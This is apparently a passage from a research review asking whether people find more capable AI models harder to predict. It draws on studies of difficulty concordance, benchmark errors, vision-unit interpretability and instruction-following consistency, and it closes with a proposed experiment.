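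The researchers distinguish two ways of improving a model. Developers scale it up by adding parameters, data and computing power, and shape it up by training it to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers. BLOOM and LLaMA include pairs of models that differ only in shaping, which helps separate the effects of shaping from those of scaling.

Each model attempted five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another city, answering science questions, and transforming information, for example by shortening the talks in a conference timetable. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million answers.

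The researchers needed to know how hard people would find each question. They already had human ratings for the science questions. For the others, they used a simple feature that tracks difficulty, such as the number of letters in an anagram or the number of carries in a sum. In their first human study, participants attempted questions and said how difficult they seemed. The researchers used these results to choose the features and convert them to a common scale from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would fail. The anagram "efe" gets 18, and a 16-letter anagram gets 97.

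Difficulty concordance is the extent to which a model's failures fall on the difficult questions. A model that solves the easiest 75% of a set and nothing else has perfect concordance, and a person who can judge difficulty will predict every result. Another model might also solve 75% of the set but do equally well at every level of difficulty, in which case it has no concordance and judging difficulty doesn't help at all. The researchers' measure is higher the more abruptly success gives way to failure as questions get harder.

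For almost all the models, success fell as difficulty rose, so a person's sense of difficulty was a useful guide. Dreyfuss and Raux, however, found that GPT-3.5's success on school mathematics was nearly unrelated to human difficulty. The results may differ because the tasks were different and because Zhou and colleagues used a much wider range of difficulty, including sums that hardly anyone could do in their head. A link that is clear over a wide range can disappear within a narrow one.

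The models had no level of difficulty below which they could be trusted, except in science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right on any task. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy questions. The shaped-up models were more accurate than the raw ones, but their correct answers were less closely related to how difficult humans find the questions.

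Prediction could get worse even while accuracy improves. The paper gives addition as an example. Early models failed at 20 + 183, so nobody used them for sums. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, and a user who had seen that would trust them with anything smaller. But the same model might solve 3913 + 92 and fail when told "Add 3913 and 92".

Larger and shaped-up models also avoided questions less often. The researchers classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant, with refusals and text that isn't an answer counted as avoidant. Among responses that weren't correct, the share that were incorrect rather than avoidant rose markedly with scale and was higher in shaped-up models. GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. Ideally, models would avoid hard questions more often than easy ones, but they didn't do so by much.

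Suppose an old model answers 20% of questions correctly and 10% wrongly, and produces something useless for the other 70%. A new model answers 65% correctly and 35% wrongly. The new model is far more capable, but it gives three and a half times as many wrong answers, and users can't easily tell which ones are wrong. Its failures are therefore harder to detect afterward. They aren't necessarily harder to predict beforehand, since a user who knew the old model would have expected it to fail most of the time. Much of the old models' avoidance was text that failed to address the question, so it is little evidence of caution.

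In the second human study, participants marked models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often marked wrong answers as correct, even when the questions weren't hard. The only exceptions were easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, where they rarely made this mistake. People can easily check these answers by redoing the sum or counting the letters.

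The first study measured how hard people find the questions, and the second measured how well they check existing answers. Neither asked anyone to predict what a model would do. The paper shows that human difficulty, one useful clue, didn't become a better guide as these models improved, but it can't show how much people's predictions would have worsened. A user who had learned that GPT-4 sometimes fails at easy anagrams, for example, might have taken that into account.

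The newer, shaped-up models were more predictable than the raw ones in one respect, their sensitivity to wording. They were less likely to switch between right and wrong answers when the researchers reworded a question, although some variability remained at every level of difficulty.

The researchers note that they left out models that use outside tools or sophisticated reasoning, which might behave differently. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, tested some of these, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They took 15 older benchmarks on which models had scored close to full marks, such as school word problems, and removed or corrected the faulty questions. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model available in January 2025 got everything right. In one question, a person stirred coffee with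 a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini, answered incorrectly when asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

So models in early 2025 still got some easy questions wrong. But the standard here was perfection, and these models rarely failed such simple tasks, whereas the LLaMA models frequently failed easy questions. Some of the failures also followed a pattern. When a question asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. Such a failure may surprise newcomers, but someone who has studied the model and knows the pattern could predict it with confidence.

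### Larger vision models and their parts

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a cleaner test of whether people predict stronger systems less well, though for a different kind of prediction. Participants predicted the behaviour of single units in image classifiers. A unit is one of the thousands of small components in a network, and it responds strongly to some images and weakly to others. Many researchers hope to understand a network by working out what each unit responds to.

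Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit of the network strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing is right 50% of the time for any network, however accurate, so this test avoids the problem of rising success rates.

The researchers tested nine networks, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each network, the researchers picked 84 units at random, and about 30 people judged each unit. The main results use about 76,000 responses that passed quality checks.

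When the example images were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, and this hardly varied between networks. They did slightly worse on the most modern designs than on GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old, but most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from roughly 60% to 85%, but it had no relation to how well people predicted their units from photographs. People did worse overall with artificial images, which a program generates to activate the unit as strongly as possible, and they seemed to do worse still on the more accurate networks.

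The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units. In the standard test, the two new photographs were those that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks, using slightly less extreme photographs from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with artificial example images it fell close to chance. People had recognised the images that activate a unit most strongly without learning much about how it responds to the rest.

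Each participant saw units from only one network, so practice on one network couldn't help with another. But this also meant that different people judged each network. With at least 63 participants per network, chance differences between the groups should be modest.

A follow-up, *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program whose scores correlate well with people's. This made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Units tended to be less interpretable in models that classify images more accurately, and the same trend appeared during the training of a single model. With so many models, the trend is unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends on the program's scores still matching people's judgments on networks that no person has judged.

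*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six large vision models and concluded that performance doesn't predict interpretability. None of its correlations was significant, but those with classification and segmentation (marking out the objects in an image) were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. With six models, even a correlation of −0.77 isn't significant by the usual standard on this test, so the result is compatible with both no relation and the decline found across 835 models. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found a mixed pattern using its own automatic measures of interpretability. Transformers, a newer design, usually scored lower, but so did the smaller and less accurate models of the older convolutional design.

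These studies provide no evidence that the parts of better vision models are easier to predict, and some evidence that they are harder. It is uncertain how far this extends to a network's outputs. A user can expect an accurate classifier to label a clear photograph of a daisy as a daisy without knowing what any unit does, and that expectation becomes safer as the classifier improves.

### Steadier models and longer answers

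Recent papers on reliability mostly measure how often or how consistently language models err, and none of them tests people's predictions. Their findings are still relevant to prediction, because if a model succeeds or fails depending on trivial changes of wording, even an expert will struggle to predict the result.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* with 541 requests that each include a checkable condition, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words. They made ten closely related versions of each request by rewording it, adding an unrelated condition or changing a detail like the word count. A model passes a request only if it satisfies all ten versions.

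| Model | Original requests satisfied | All ten versions satisfied | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |

The newer model is much more consistent, partly because a model that seldom fails will seldom fail on any of ten attempts. If GPT-5 satisfied each version 95.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in 66% of cases. It passed all ten in 78%, so its failures tend to cluster on particular requests. On the same assumption, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have passed all ten in fewer than 1% of cases, but it did so in 28%, so its failures cluster even more. Clustering makes failures easier to predict, because someone who has seen a model fail at one version of a request has good reason to expect it to fail at the next.

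The models that satisfy the most requests are also not always the most consistent when those requests are changed slightly. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the open models for satisfying the original requests but 7th for satisfying all ten versions. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many successes into failures, an effect no user could plausibly foresee.

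*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that bigger models are less reliable. The paper estimates the share of factual statements that are unsupported at the start and end of long answers. On one benchmark, the smallest Qwen3 model began with 63% unsupported, and that share grew by 14% over the answer. The largest began with only 11%, but its share grew by 153%.

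The 153% growth starts from a low base. The figures imply that about 72% of the small model's statements were unsupported by the end of its answers, compared with about 28% of the large model's. Over whole answers, evidence supported 37% of the small model's statements and 75% of the large one's. The larger model was more accurate throughout, and was "less reliable" only in the sense that its errors grew by a larger percentage.

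Someone who checked the first few statements of the large model's answer, found them correct and trusted the rest would still underestimate its later error rate, which was two and a half times as high. The beginning of the small model's answer was representative of the whole. But a reader who knew that the large model made more errors later in its answer could use that to predict where errors are likely. The paper tested no readers, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

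Statistical predictors offer another indirect comparison. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the assessor based on rated demands had a clearly lower AUC on new benchmarks for o1 than for GPT-4o, which hints that the stronger model's failures were harder to predict. But this is only one pair of models, and o1 solves more of the easy questions, so its failures may be among questions that are more alike.

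### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test would have the same people predict the performance of increasingly capable models. Researchers could take four models from one developer, released about a year apart, and write new tasks that couldn't have been in any model's training data. They would run each model several times on every task, so that one lucky answer didn't count as a reliable success. Each participant would study the same number of marked results from each model, then estimate the probability that the model would succeed on tasks new to the participant.

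The researchers would hold the success rate constant by choosing test tasks so that each model succeeded on half of them, and would tell participants this. Always predicting success would then be right 50% of the time for every model. With 200 successes and 200 failures, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so a fall of 0.1 between the oldest model and the newest would be easy to detect.

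Fixing the rate would put harder tasks in a strong model's test than in a weak model's, because a strong model fails mainly on hard tasks. Participants might then do worse simply because they understood the tasks less well. The researchers could reduce this problem by pairing each failure with a success on a task that people find about as hard. They could also have participants predict how other people would do on the same tasks. If predictions got worse for the newer models but not for people, task difficulty couldn't be the whole explanation.

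A second test should use an ordinary sample of tasks and leave each model's success rate as it is, because that is what users face. The researchers would count the failures that participants didn't foresee and the predicted failures that didn't happen. The two tests could easily give different results. Participants might get worse at telling the newest model's failures from its successes and still be surprised by far fewer failures, because it fails so rarely.

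The order of the models would have to vary between participants, since people improve with practice. Using different people for each model, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, removes that problem but requires many more participants. Some participants should be regular users of the models and others newcomers, because experience may matter more for a model whose errors are odd but consistent.

The hardest part would be finding enough failures. A model that succeeds 60% of the time fails about 200 of 500 tasks, but finding that many failures in a model that succeeds 99% of the time takes about 20,000 tasks. The answer key must also be nearly perfect. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. At that rate, 1,000 questions would include about 50 faulty ones, so a model that truly failed on 10 could appear to fail on as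 many as 60. Participants who correctly predicted its successes on the faulty questions would then be marked wrong.

Participants should also predict the model's answer on some tasks, including which mistake the model will make if it fails. Yudkowsky's argument is about these predictions as well as predictions of success, so scoring only success or failure would test only half of it.
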